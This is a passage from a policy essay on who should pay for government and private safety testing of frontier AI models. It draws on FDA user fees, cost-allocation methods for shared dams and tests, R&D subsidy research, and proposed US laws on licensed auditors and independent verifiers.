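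The FDA disputed Carpenter's data and published its own, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among the deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, said the agency would not approve a drug it was not ready to approve, and could always refuse one. Carpenter admitted some mistakes, said the FDA's records also contained errors, and recalculated. The new rates were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

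Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the result is sensitive to small errors. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about four. Difficult drugs also take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline, which could explain the gap without any rushing by the FDA. But Carpenter's deadline drugs also had more problems than those approved after the deadline, which should have been the most difficult of all. He did not claim to know that the FDA had rushed any particular decision.

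In 2012, Carpenter and three co-authors published another study linking time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data set contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious variables. They reran the regressions with cleaned data and plausible controls, and disputed the link.

Two other studies measured review time directly and reached different results. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how new it was, how ill its patients were, and whether it was already on sale abroad. Drugs reviewed faster had more serious reactions, including more hospitalisations and deaths. Whether a company had paid a fee made little difference once she accounted for review speed. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster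 FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found that newer kinds of drug caused more serious events. He did not find that review length mattered after adjusting for this and for how long each drug had already been on sale abroad.

Long-run comparisons also conflict. Several, including the FDA's own, found that the share of drugs withdrawn hardly changed after 1992. Wolfe cited newer research finding that black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common. Both could be true if the FDA now warns about drugs that it would once have left alone or withdrawn.

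The research gives some reason to worry about deadlines and much less to worry about the fees themselves, but it can't rule out subtler effects of depending on industry money. Drug companies negotiate the FDA's performance goals with the agency every five years, when the fee programme comes up for renewal, and the FDA would lose a large part of its income if Congress let the programme lapse. This gives the FDA a reason to keep the companies satisfied, whatever the adverse-event data show.

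The European platforms have no comparable influence over their regulator. In 2025 the Commission opened four formal proceedings against platforms and imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X. The fine was almost three times what the Commission spent on supervising all the platforms that year. This is only one year of enforcement, but it suggests that a regulator funded by an industry can still fine companies in it, at least when the law sets the fee and the companies don't negotiate the regulator's targets.

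### What carries over to AI

The easiest practice to borrow is charging companies for work they request. A packer pays for the inspector's overtime, a car manufacturer pays for a rating it asked for, and a reactor operator pays for the hours NRC staff spend on its application. A developer that wants weekly rounds of attack and repair before a launch is making a similar request. Four CAISI employees working for six weeks would put in 960 hours. At the NRC's standard rate, the bill would be about $324,000, roughly twice the employees' salary and overhead as estimated from the Institute for Progress's figure. At the NRC's reduced rate for advanced reactors, it would be about $148,000. A frontier developer could easily afford either bill.

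Annual fees are harder to copy because so few companies develop frontier models. Five American developers have testing agreements with CAISI. If they split the $27 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027 equally, each would pay $5.4 million, slightly less than a power company pays for one reactor. They could afford that, but if one left the market, the others' bills would rise by a quarter. The NRC had this problem with its small facilities and moved part of the cost to taxpayers. A lawsuit from one of only five payers would also be awkward for the regulator, and in Europe several of the largest platforms have sued every year.

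The European fee already applies to one AI developer. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The Commission classed it as a very large search engine, and OpenAI must meet the stricter rules by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). The fee covers supervision of ChatGPT as a service, such as how it deals with illegal content, so it does not pay for dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may owe nothing, because the fee is capped at a share of profit and the company has spent far more than it earned for most of its existence. A fee for frontier developers with the same cap could exempt companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so computing power or revenue would be a sounder basis.

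The speed of AI releases makes the drug research more worrying. The FDA's standard deadline is ten months, and AI developers often replace their leading models sooner than that. The White House's framework offers the government at most 30 days of early access. If Carpenter is right that the ten-month deadline affected decisions, a tester whose income depended on finishing within 30 days would be under much greater pressure. The NRC can charge for each reactor because a reactor runs for decades, but an annual charge for each AI model would often outlast the model, so the fee would have to be charged per developer.

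A company that pays the FDA or a meat inspector can expect a definite answer, but AI testers have no agreed pass mark. AISI could report how many hacking exercises Claude Mythos Preview solved, but no government has said what score would be too high for release. Charging for a verdict makes little sense until somebody defines a pass mark. Crash ratings avoid this problem because NHTSA awards stars without deciding whether a car may be sold. CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek with American models works in much the same way.

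A rating improves products only if buyers care about it. Car buyers have reason to care about crash-test stars, because the stars mainly describe how well a car protects the people inside it, who are usually the ones paying. NHTSA decided only in 2024 to add pedestrian protection to its ratings. An AI model's safeguard against biological weapons protects strangers, as a softer bonnet does. Published AI ratings would therefore work best for flaws that hurt the user, such as leaked files, but companies already have good commercial reasons to fix those.

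NHTSA can test cars without the manufacturer's help because it can buy them from any dealer. Testers can do the same with an AI model if its weights are free to download. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, testers could buy access like other customers, but only after launch, with the safeguards switched on and under terms that forbid attacks. The most important tests need the developer's cooperation, so a government that bills developers for testing but cannot compel access risks losing it.

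Publishing test results poses a risk for AI that it didn't for cars, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen might teach people how to cause harm, while a film of a car crash does not. The NRC deals with a similar risk by publishing reports on reactor safety but withholding the details of its findings on plant security. The companies it inspects pay for both kinds of inspection. A developer could likewise pay for a test whose details stay secret, but the public would then have to trust that the tester had been as strict with a paying company as with anyone else.

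## How could the benefit and the cost of a test be divided?

One test can warn a government about a model and also show the developer how to repair it, so somebody has to decide how much each should pay. Lawmakers, judges and economists have used at least five rules to divide such costs. Depending on the rule, the developer could pay anything from nothing to the full price of the same test.

In a hypothetical example, CAISI spends $1 million testing an unreleased model. The testers measure how much the model could help someone attack a power station or make a biological weapon, and they give the results to the security agencies. They also attack the developer's safeguards and show its engineers what to fix. The public part, which is the work for the security agencies, would cost $800,000 on its own, and the developer could buy its part from a private firm for $500,000. Doing both together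 saves $300,000 because the testers have to learn the model and build their simulated networks only once.

### Main purpose and incremental cost

Most American state judges ask what public spending is mainly for. If officials divided costs the same way, and CAISI ran the test mainly to protect the public, the developer would pay nothing. Nobody would have to estimate how the benefit is shared. The rule also fits ordinary practice, since a city doesn't bill shopkeepers for police patrols on their street. But it assigns the whole cost to one side, so the developer would pay nothing whether it got 5% of the benefit or 45%, and officials write the statement of purpose themselves. In the example, taxpayers would pay 200 more than a purely public test would have cost them.

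The developer could instead pay that 200, the incremental cost of its part. Taxpayers would pay 800, the same as they would have spent without the developer, so they would not be subsidising it.

In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for an incremental-cost rule in another part of the AI industry, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The Ratepayer Protection Act concerns data centres, which can use so much electricity that a utility has to build new lines or power plants. The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), covers data centres with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. They would have to pay the "full, incremental cost" of the upgrades they need, even if they later closed or cancelled their contracts, and provide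 guarantees or contributions before the utility built anything.

State regulators would have to consider this standard but could reject it. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in a 57 to 43 vote, arguing that it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026).

The same rule would favour an AI developer much more than a data centre. A utility may have to build a whole power plant for one new customer, so the customer's incremental cost is high. A testing institute has already built much of what the developer's part requires, so the incremental cost is low. In the example, the developer gets work worth 500 for 200.

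How much each side owes also depends on which side officials treat as joining later. If the developer had already planned its own test and CAISI joined in, the public part would be the addition, and CAISI and the developer would each owe 500. The bill's provision on cancelled contracts would be useful in testing no matter which side came first, because a developer that asks for extra work and then drops the launch has still caused the cost.

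### Avoided cost and the full charge

Under an avoided-cost rule, the developer pays what it would have spent without the government's help, which is 500 in the example. It ends up no better or worse off, and taxpayers keep the whole saving of 300. European judges reasoned similarly about Belgium's cattle tests, and British subsidy law raises a similar question.

Only the developer knows what it would have spent, however, and it has an incentive to understate the amount. The rule can also reward carelessness, because a developer that had planned no testing would owe nothing, while a more careful rival would owe 500 for the same service. Officials could reduce the problem by charging for any testing that the law or the developer's own published policy requires, whether or not the developer had planned it.

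The simplest rule is to charge the identifiable recipient the full cost, because officials need to know only what the test cost and who received it. Federal policy on user fees prescribes this rule where the public gains only as a consequence of the help to one company. It suits a test that the developer ordered and that gave the government no other useful information. In the example, though, the developer would pay 1,000 for something it could buy elsewhere for 500, and taxpayers would pay nothing for their share of the benefit. Since testing is voluntary, the developer would probably refuse and hire the private firm, and the government would learn nothing.

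### Sharing the joint cost

Under the fifth rule, each side pays the cost that it alone adds, and the two sides split the rest. The developer's part adds 200 to the cost of the public test, and the public part adds 500 to the cost of the developer's test. Economists call these amounts separable costs. They total 700, leaving a joint cost of 300 that officials cannot trace to either side.

To split the joint cost of 300, officials work out how much each side still stands to gain after paying its separable cost. Nobody would pay more for a test than the same result costs elsewhere, so the developer's benefit is capped at 500 and the public's at 800. That leaves the developer 300 after its separable cost of 200, and the public 300 after its separable cost of 500. Because these amounts are equal, each side pays half of the joint cost, or 150. The developer's total bill is 350 and the public's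 is 650.

The cap on benefits matters a good deal in safety testing because a warning that prevents an epidemic could be worth a very large sum. If officials valued the public's gain at $500 million and the developer's at $5 million, and divided the cost in that proportion, the developer would pay about 10, far less than the 200 its part adds to the cost. But the government could buy the same warning for 800, so taking part in the joint test can't be worth more than 800 to it.

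American engineers worked out methods of this kind for dams that served several purposes. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) reports that in the 1930s the staff of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, considered splitting the joint cost equally or in proportion to what was saved for each purpose by sharing a dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has preferred the version with capped benefits, known as separable costs–remaining benefits, since federal agencies agreed on it in March 1954.

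The mathematician Lloyd Shapley reached a similar division by a different method in 1953. He supposed that the parties join a project one at a time and that each pays whatever its arrival adds to the cost. Each party's Shapley value is its average payment over every possible order, so no one has to decide who counts as the newcomer. The developer pays 500 if it joins first and 200 if it joins second, for an average of 350. The public pays 800 if it joins first and 500 if it joins second, for an average of 650.

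The two methods agree here because there are two parties and each values the test at no less than its stand-alone cost. In that case, what each has left after its separable cost equals the total saving from working together, so both methods split that saving equally. They differ when one party values the test at less than its stand-alone cost. If the findings were worth only 300 to the developer, it would have 100 left after its separable cost, against the public's 300. It would then pay a quarter of the joint cost, for a total bill of 275. Shapley's formula uses only costs, so it would still charge the developer 350, which is more than the test is worth to it.

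| Rule | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Developer saves, compared with testing alone | Taxpayers save, compared with testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, if public | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −200 |
| Incremental cost | 200 | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Shared joint cost | 350 | 650 | 150 | 150 |
| Avoided cost | 500 | 500 | 0 | 300 |
| Full charge | 1,000 | 0 | −500 | 800 |

Any bill between 200 and 500 leaves both sides at least as well off as if each had tested alone. Within that range, the bill only determines how they divide the saving of 300. Sharing the joint cost also gives the developer less to gain from misleading the government. If the developer persuaded CAISI that its own test would have cost 400 instead of 500, its avoided-cost bill would fall by 100 but its shared bill would fall by only 50.

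The method works less well with more parties. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared seven ways of dividing the cost of a water system among 18 Swedish municipalities, combined into six groups. Dividing the cost by population would have charged the group around Malmö 34.2 million kronor, although it could supply itself for 20.8 million. The method that the Army Corps prefers charged three neighbouring groups a total of 29.8 million for water they could have provided together for 27.3 million. It also lowered one group's bill when the total cost rose by 4 million.

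Young and colleagues thought no single method was best, but that the Corps's method might be among the worst in principle. Those particular faults cannot arise between two parties, which is a good reason to divide the cost of each AI test separately between one government and one developer. CAISI would need cost estimates for 63 combinations of parties to divide a whole year's programme fairly among taxpayers and the five American developers it has agreements with.

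### Would the developer have paid for the test anyway?

The avoided-cost rule depends on additionality, so officials need to know how a developer reacts to free testing. If the developer cancels its own test because CAISI is doing the work, public money has displaced private money, an effect called crowding out. If the developer carries on as before, CAISI's test is additional. Public money can also attract private money, or crowd it in, for instance when a developer hires more safety engineers because of CAISI's findings.

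Nobody appears to have measured these effects for AI testing. The closest research concerns government subsidies for companies' research and development (R&D). *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) pooled 347 estimates, from 25 studies, of how subsidies affect private spending. About 8% of the estimates showed crowding out. After adjusting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results, the paper concluded that, on average, companies spend an extra $1 of public support on R&D and add about 7.5 cents of their own.

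Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about twenty years of research and is more optimistic, since most of the studies found crowding in. He also warned that results depend on the context and that selective publication may have inflated them. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that 40–45% of estimates show either no extra private spending or crowding out. For military research, perhaps the closest match to national-security testing, SUERF's *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending* reports no significant effect on private R&D in the first years and clear crowding in after that.

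These averages hide a difference between small and large firms that matters more for AI. Bajgar and Srholec (2023), in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?*, studied a Czech programme that paid out about €340 million, comparing companies whose proposals scored just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. Subsidised firms with fewer than 250 employees spent more of their own money on R&D, both during the project and afterwards. Larger firms replaced some of their own money with the government's, and the effects mostly disappeared when the project ended. In the later published version, *Crowding in or crowding out?*, the smaller firms' R&D rose by about 2.3 units for each unit of subsidy. The results differed partly because small firms had more trouble raising money.

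Bajgar and Srholec suggest another reason, which is that a large company runs many projects at once and can easily submit one it would have done anyway. A frontier developer could likewise ask CAISI for a test the developer had already planned. It can also raise money far more easily than a small Czech manufacturer. The research therefore gives more reason to expect displacement at OpenAI or Google than the average results suggest.

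These studies are still weak evidence about AI. A subsidy gives a company cash, while CAISI gives it work that the company may be unable to buy, such as a test that relies on classified knowledge. The studies also measure spending rather than safety, and a developer could keep its testing budget unchanged while leaving tests for the most serious dangers to the government. And CAISI tests nearly all the leading American developers, so there is no group of similar companies that narrowly missed out to compare them with.

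Companies can also disguise what they would have spent. Fornaro cites research that found companies relabelled other spending as R&D to qualify for Chinese tax incentives. A developer negotiating an avoided-cost fee would be tempted to do the opposite and label its safety testing as other spending.

CAISI could itself produce better evidence on whether developers do less of their own testing when it tests their models. It could ask for a developer's testing plan and budget before saying what it intends to test, then compare them with what the developer does later. If it had time to test for only one of two dangers, it could choose at random and see whether developers cut back their own work on the one it chose.

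The R&D literature also offers a rough guide to how the benefits divide. According to Fornaro, a study of Finnish subsidies estimated that companies kept about 60% of the returns and the rest went to others. Developers presumably keep a much smaller share of the benefits of a safeguard against biological weapons. Another study, of European grants to small firms, separated the effect of the money from that of the approval that came with it, and found that the approval alone did not improve the firms' performance. That is some reason not to place a high value on the endorsement a developer gets from a government test, at least when the developer is already well known.

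### Secrecy, foreigners, rivals and models nobody pays for

When findings stay secret, the public's benefit depends on what the security agencies do with them. If the agencies shelve part of the report, the test might be worth 600 to the public instead of 800. The public would then have only 100 left after its separable cost, while the developer would still have 300. The developer would therefore pay three-quarters of the joint cost, raising its bill from 350 to 425. That seems fair if the developer asked for the secrecy, but not if the government imposed it, because officials could then raise a company's bill by neglecting the report. Only someone with a security clearance could check whether the 600 was right.

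A government must also decide whose benefit counts. AISI tests American models that people use all over the world, and a better safeguard protects people abroad as much as people in Britain. If ministers counted only the benefit to British residents, some tests would look like poor value. The cost-sharing method avoids much of this problem, because AISI would pay the same for its own warning however many people abroad also benefited.

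Governments could still save by sharing the public part among themselves. Britain and the United States would pay 800 each if they ran it separately and 400 each if they ran it once together. Their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that they can do this, at least for models from a third country.

The developer's nationality doesn't affect what the test costs, so it shouldn't affect how the benefit and cost are divided. But it would if officials counted exports and jobs as public benefits. U.S. officials would then credit a test of GPT-6 Astra with more public benefit than British officials would. Officials should list such gains separately from safety, so that readers can see whether the test would be worth running for safety alone.

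Rivals gain when testers reuse a method. Suppose that 250 of the 300 in joint cost went on a simulated power network, which CAISI then used to test models from four other companies. If the first developer paid its full portion of the 250, it would be helping to pay for its rivals' tests. Spreading the 250 over all five tests brings the network's cost to 50 per test, which lowers the total cost of the first test to 800 and the developer's bill from 350 to 250.

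A company that only reads a published method or runs AISI's free software adds nothing to the cost, so it would owe nothing under an incremental-cost rule. Nobody could trace all of these companies anyway. Fornaro describes American energy grants to small companies. Inventors in different fields and in other countries later cited the patents that came from those grants.

Models with downloadable weights often have no owner who would pay for testing. Moonshot did not order the test of Kimi K3, so its separable cost and its avoided cost were both zero. Taxpayers therefore bear the whole cost under every rule except the full charge, and there is no obvious party to bill for that when everyone can read the report. Companies that sell access to such a model on their own servers have something to gain from a test. If one of them asked for a test of the exact version it sells, officials could bill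 it on the same terms as any other developer.

### Who decides, and on what records

Legislators are best placed to choose the rule because they can also authorise the fee, and the agency that runs the tests would then apply it. For federal dams, the agency that builds and operates a project also divides its cost unless legislation specifies the method, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1*. CAISI and AISI know best what their work costs, but they depend on developers' goodwill, and the easiest way to keep it is to call every test public. An outside auditor, such as the GAO in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain, should therefore recheck a sample of the divisions. Judges could then mainly consider whether the agency had followed the rule, though in Arizona they would also consider whether the price was fair.

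The two sides should agree on the division before the test starts. Young and colleagues point out that parties usually choose a method before anyone knows the final cost, so the agreement also has to cover overruns. With two parties, the cost-sharing method splits an overrun equally. If the test in the example cost 1,100, the developer would pay 400 and taxpayers 700. A developer has little control over how efficiently CAISI works, so it could reasonably ask for a maximum price.

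To divide the cost of a dam, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers needs estimates for the whole project, for the project without each of its purposes, and for the most likely alternative that would serve each purpose alone. A testing institute could build similar estimates from ordinary records. Timesheets and computing logs would have to show which part of the test each hour of work and each token was used for. Quotes from private testers such as SecureBio or Irregular would show what the developer's part would cost elsewhere. The most useful record would be the developer's testing plan, dated before its first meeting with the government.

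The agency could bring all this together in a written benefit finding of two or three pages. It should include:

- who asked for the test, which danger it concerns, and who would be hurt if the model proved dangerous;
- what testing the developer had already planned or had a legal duty to do;
- the estimated cost of the whole test, the public part alone and the developer's part alone, with the evidence for each figure;
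- who will see the results and when, and which side asked for any secrecy;
- the rule the agency applied, what each side will pay, and the reason for any waiver;
- after the test, the final cost and what the agencies and the developer did with the results.

The agency could publish most of this even when it doesn't publish the results, because a cost estimate contains no attack instructions. It would need to withhold only the description of the danger and some details of the developer's plans. For small tests, the paperwork could cost more than the fee brings in, so legislators might set a threshold, perhaps $100,000, below which the agency charges a standard price or nothing.

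## Who should pay for testing AI models?

A rule for dividing the cost of a test is useful only when a government runs the test. Several of the plans before Congress in December 2026 would instead make developers hire private testers. Others would expand government testing or charge developers for the regulator's work. None of the plans is law, although New York has enacted a levy that starts in January 2027. The plans also differ over who chooses the tester and who owns the findings, and those choices affect a tester's independence at least as much as who pays it.

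### Taxes and the government's own testers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is ten times CAISI's current funding, and more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. According to a CQ Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, CAISI would also keep fees for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the government would license to check developers. CAISI's duties would include writing voluntary standards for AI security, on matters such as tampering with models, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary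 from Trahan's office.

The $300 million is not guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. In 2022 Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but later appropriated about $9 billion.

The main argument for funding testing with taxes is that the tester doesn't depend on the developer for money. CAISI would lose no income if it published an embarrassing report on OpenAI. But taxes don't protect a tester from politicians. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader. In April its new director lost the job within days, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).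 Some critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money.

A different source of money would not have prevented any of this, since a Commerce Secretary could just as easily silence a centre funded by fees. A legal duty to publish would help more. Congress could also fund CAISI for several years at a time, much as British ministers have planned AISI's budget up to 2030.

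Another argument for public testing is that it keeps expertise inside the government. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, relies on this argument most. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when the sponsors published an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors' announcement doesn't name a funding source, so taxpayers would presumably pay unless the final text adds a fee.

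The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed private assessors. It argues that specialists in the industry have the expertise, more capacity than the government, and a reason to compete. The point about capacity is strong, because CAISI is small and cannot match what AI companies pay.

But licensing private assessors also takes expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill the think tank was praising, an official must find that "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate before granting a licence, and must decide when new technology has made an assessor's methods obsolete. Someone who has never tested a frontier model would struggle to make either decision. Government testers are therefore worth paying for even if private firms do most of the work. Some tests, such as those that use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, could hardly be given to a private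 firm.

### Registration fees, levies and charters

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill follows the June draft in many ways but would raise much less money. Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to "large" developers, meaning those that have trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. To build or run a frontier model, these companies would have to file a yearly statement of their owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee.

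Under section 4(k)(4), the fee must cover "the expenses of administering this subsection", and the subsection deals only with registration. The fee would therefore pay for keeping a list, but not for testing models or licensing IVOs. Even if the registry needed three people, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each, and only five developers had to register, each developer would owe $210,000 a year.

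The rest of the regulator's work would need money from somewhere else. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its list of definitions, yet gives the new official 180 days to write the main regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the bill's nine sections and mentions no appropriation, so the $300 million in the June draft seems to have been dropped by July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the text by 29 November, so the July clause is the most reliable guide to the fee.

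New York's levy is broader. Under the state's RAISE Act, large developers will pay assessments towards the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervision. The office will oversee developers' safety plans and incident reports, so the levy will mostly pay for supervision rather than tests. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have threatened the levy, because its sponsors aimed its limits on state law partly at the RAISE Act. The revised version would preserve state laws that are more protective.

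Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has made the most far-reaching proposal, the National AI Charter Act, which is a published framework and not yet a bill. Under it, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, which would manage federal testing, and high-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal modelled the scheme on the supervision of national banks, whose regulator is also funded mainly by charges to the banks.

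All three charges follow the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. A power company pays for the inspection of its reactors, and taxpayers who never use a chatbot have some reason to object to paying for the inspection of OpenAI's models. The companies can also afford it. If five developers split the full $100 million a year in the June draft equally, each would pay $20 million. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion in three years, or an average of at least $3.3 billion a year, so $20 million would be at most about 0.6% of its average annual spending.

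The best objection to a levy is that it charges developers for supervision, not for risk. A careless developer and a careful one would owe the same amount, so neither would have a new reason to make its models safer. Legal liability for harm targets risk better, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But liability applies only after harm has happened, and a company can pay out no more than it owns. It also doesn't pay anyone to look for dangers beforehand, so a legislature might sensibly want both a levy and liability.

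One objection to fees is that they may burden small firms, but a size threshold solves this problem. Jayapal's framework reaches companies below $1 billion and does not define an AI company, so a three-person start-up might need a charter. The burden on small firms is hardly a problem for the FRONTIER Act or for a draft bill from Anthropic, which covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion.

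The other objection, that fees make a regulator depend on the companies it supervises, is harder to answer. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, supplied 12% to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a 2010 review by two federal inspectors general. The regulator had found weaknesses at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them. If five companies paid equal fees to an AI regulator, each would supply 20% of its fee income, so losing one would remove a larger share of income than losing Washington Mutual did.

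Defenders of fees can reply that the terms of funding matter more than its source. The European Commission's fine on X and the research on drug deadlines both support this view, and are reasons to set the fee formula in statute so that companies never bargain over it with the regulator. Congress could also send the fees to the Treasury and vote the regulator a budget. The regulator would then depend on the appropriations committees instead of the companies, as CAISI does now, since no arrangement removes both kinds of dependence.

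### Auditors whom the developer hires

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire a private firm for an independent audit each year. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an IVO, another private firm, for a separate check.

The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, and the IVO would check whether the framework was good enough. If the framework promised to test before each launch whether the model could help with cyberattacks, the auditor would check that the test took place. The IVO might object that the company had allowed the model only 2.5 million tokens per task, when AISI found that some tasks need 50 million.

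Section 4(c) lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids tying the payment to the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Section 5, on IVOs, doesn't mention payment, but a company that must "retain" an assessor will ordinarily have to pay it. The cost would be small for companies of this size. An IVO that assigned 15 technical staff to one developer, at $350,000 each, would cost about $5.3 million a year, or 0.16% of the $3.3 billion a year that the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI.

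The developer would not fully control the findings. At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe its repairs, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether they are adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The public sees only a copy that the developer redacts and publishes within 30 days, and the government's copies are exempt from freedom of information requests.

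Supporters have compared IVOs with crash-test laboratories. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which defended the June draft, called verification an "independent crash test", with CAISI and other agencies deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Having public agencies set the standard is a strength of that draft. But in American crash tests the government chooses and buys the car, whereas an IVO would work for the model's developer.

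An auditing firm might go easy on a client that pays it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in September that audits must be mandatory and independent. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) likewise wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that monitors inside companies should be "truly independent" and that the law should require every company to have them.

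A developer can choose the most accommodating licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and replace it when the contract ends. This can put pressure on the IVO without a bribe or even a conversation. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so an IVO that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

Financial auditing shows the risk of conflicts of interest when companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause would not bar such sales unless officials read "financial interest" broadly. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest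 rules.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore risk its whole business by being lenient with one client. IVOs would also have to disclose their sources of funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent they are.

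That is a serious deterrent, but a catastrophe may never happen, or may come years after the lenient report, so an assessor could discount it. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. By law, an IVO that followed the rules could not have committed wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, but it removes the sanction that accounting firms fear most.

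The licence rules also require an applicant to show its independence from the AI industry, although most of its income as an IVO would come from a few AI companies. Officials could read this requirement as a ban on investments, shared directors and side contracts, which is probably what the sponsors meant.

Hired auditors also need agreed methods to defend their findings, whoever pays them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes third-party audits, evaluations for severe risks and a safety condition for government purchases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), these requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. When a client objects to a finding, an accountant can point to a written standard, but an AI auditor without an agreed method can offer only its own judgement against that of a client with far more staff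 and data.

Two other plans rely on outside assessors. Schiff's MONITOR Act would use IVOs and require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Developers would then have more reason to want a lenient assessor, because a product launch might depend on it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm's summary describes the evaluators' duties but not their pay.

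The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Congress has not yet created a licence for such auditors, so the developers will presumably choose and pay them. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but as of early November the administration had not said how it would check that they complied. The deadline should at least show how many qualified auditors there are, which Congress needs to know before it requires every large developer to have one.

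### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers already give outside evaluators access to their models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

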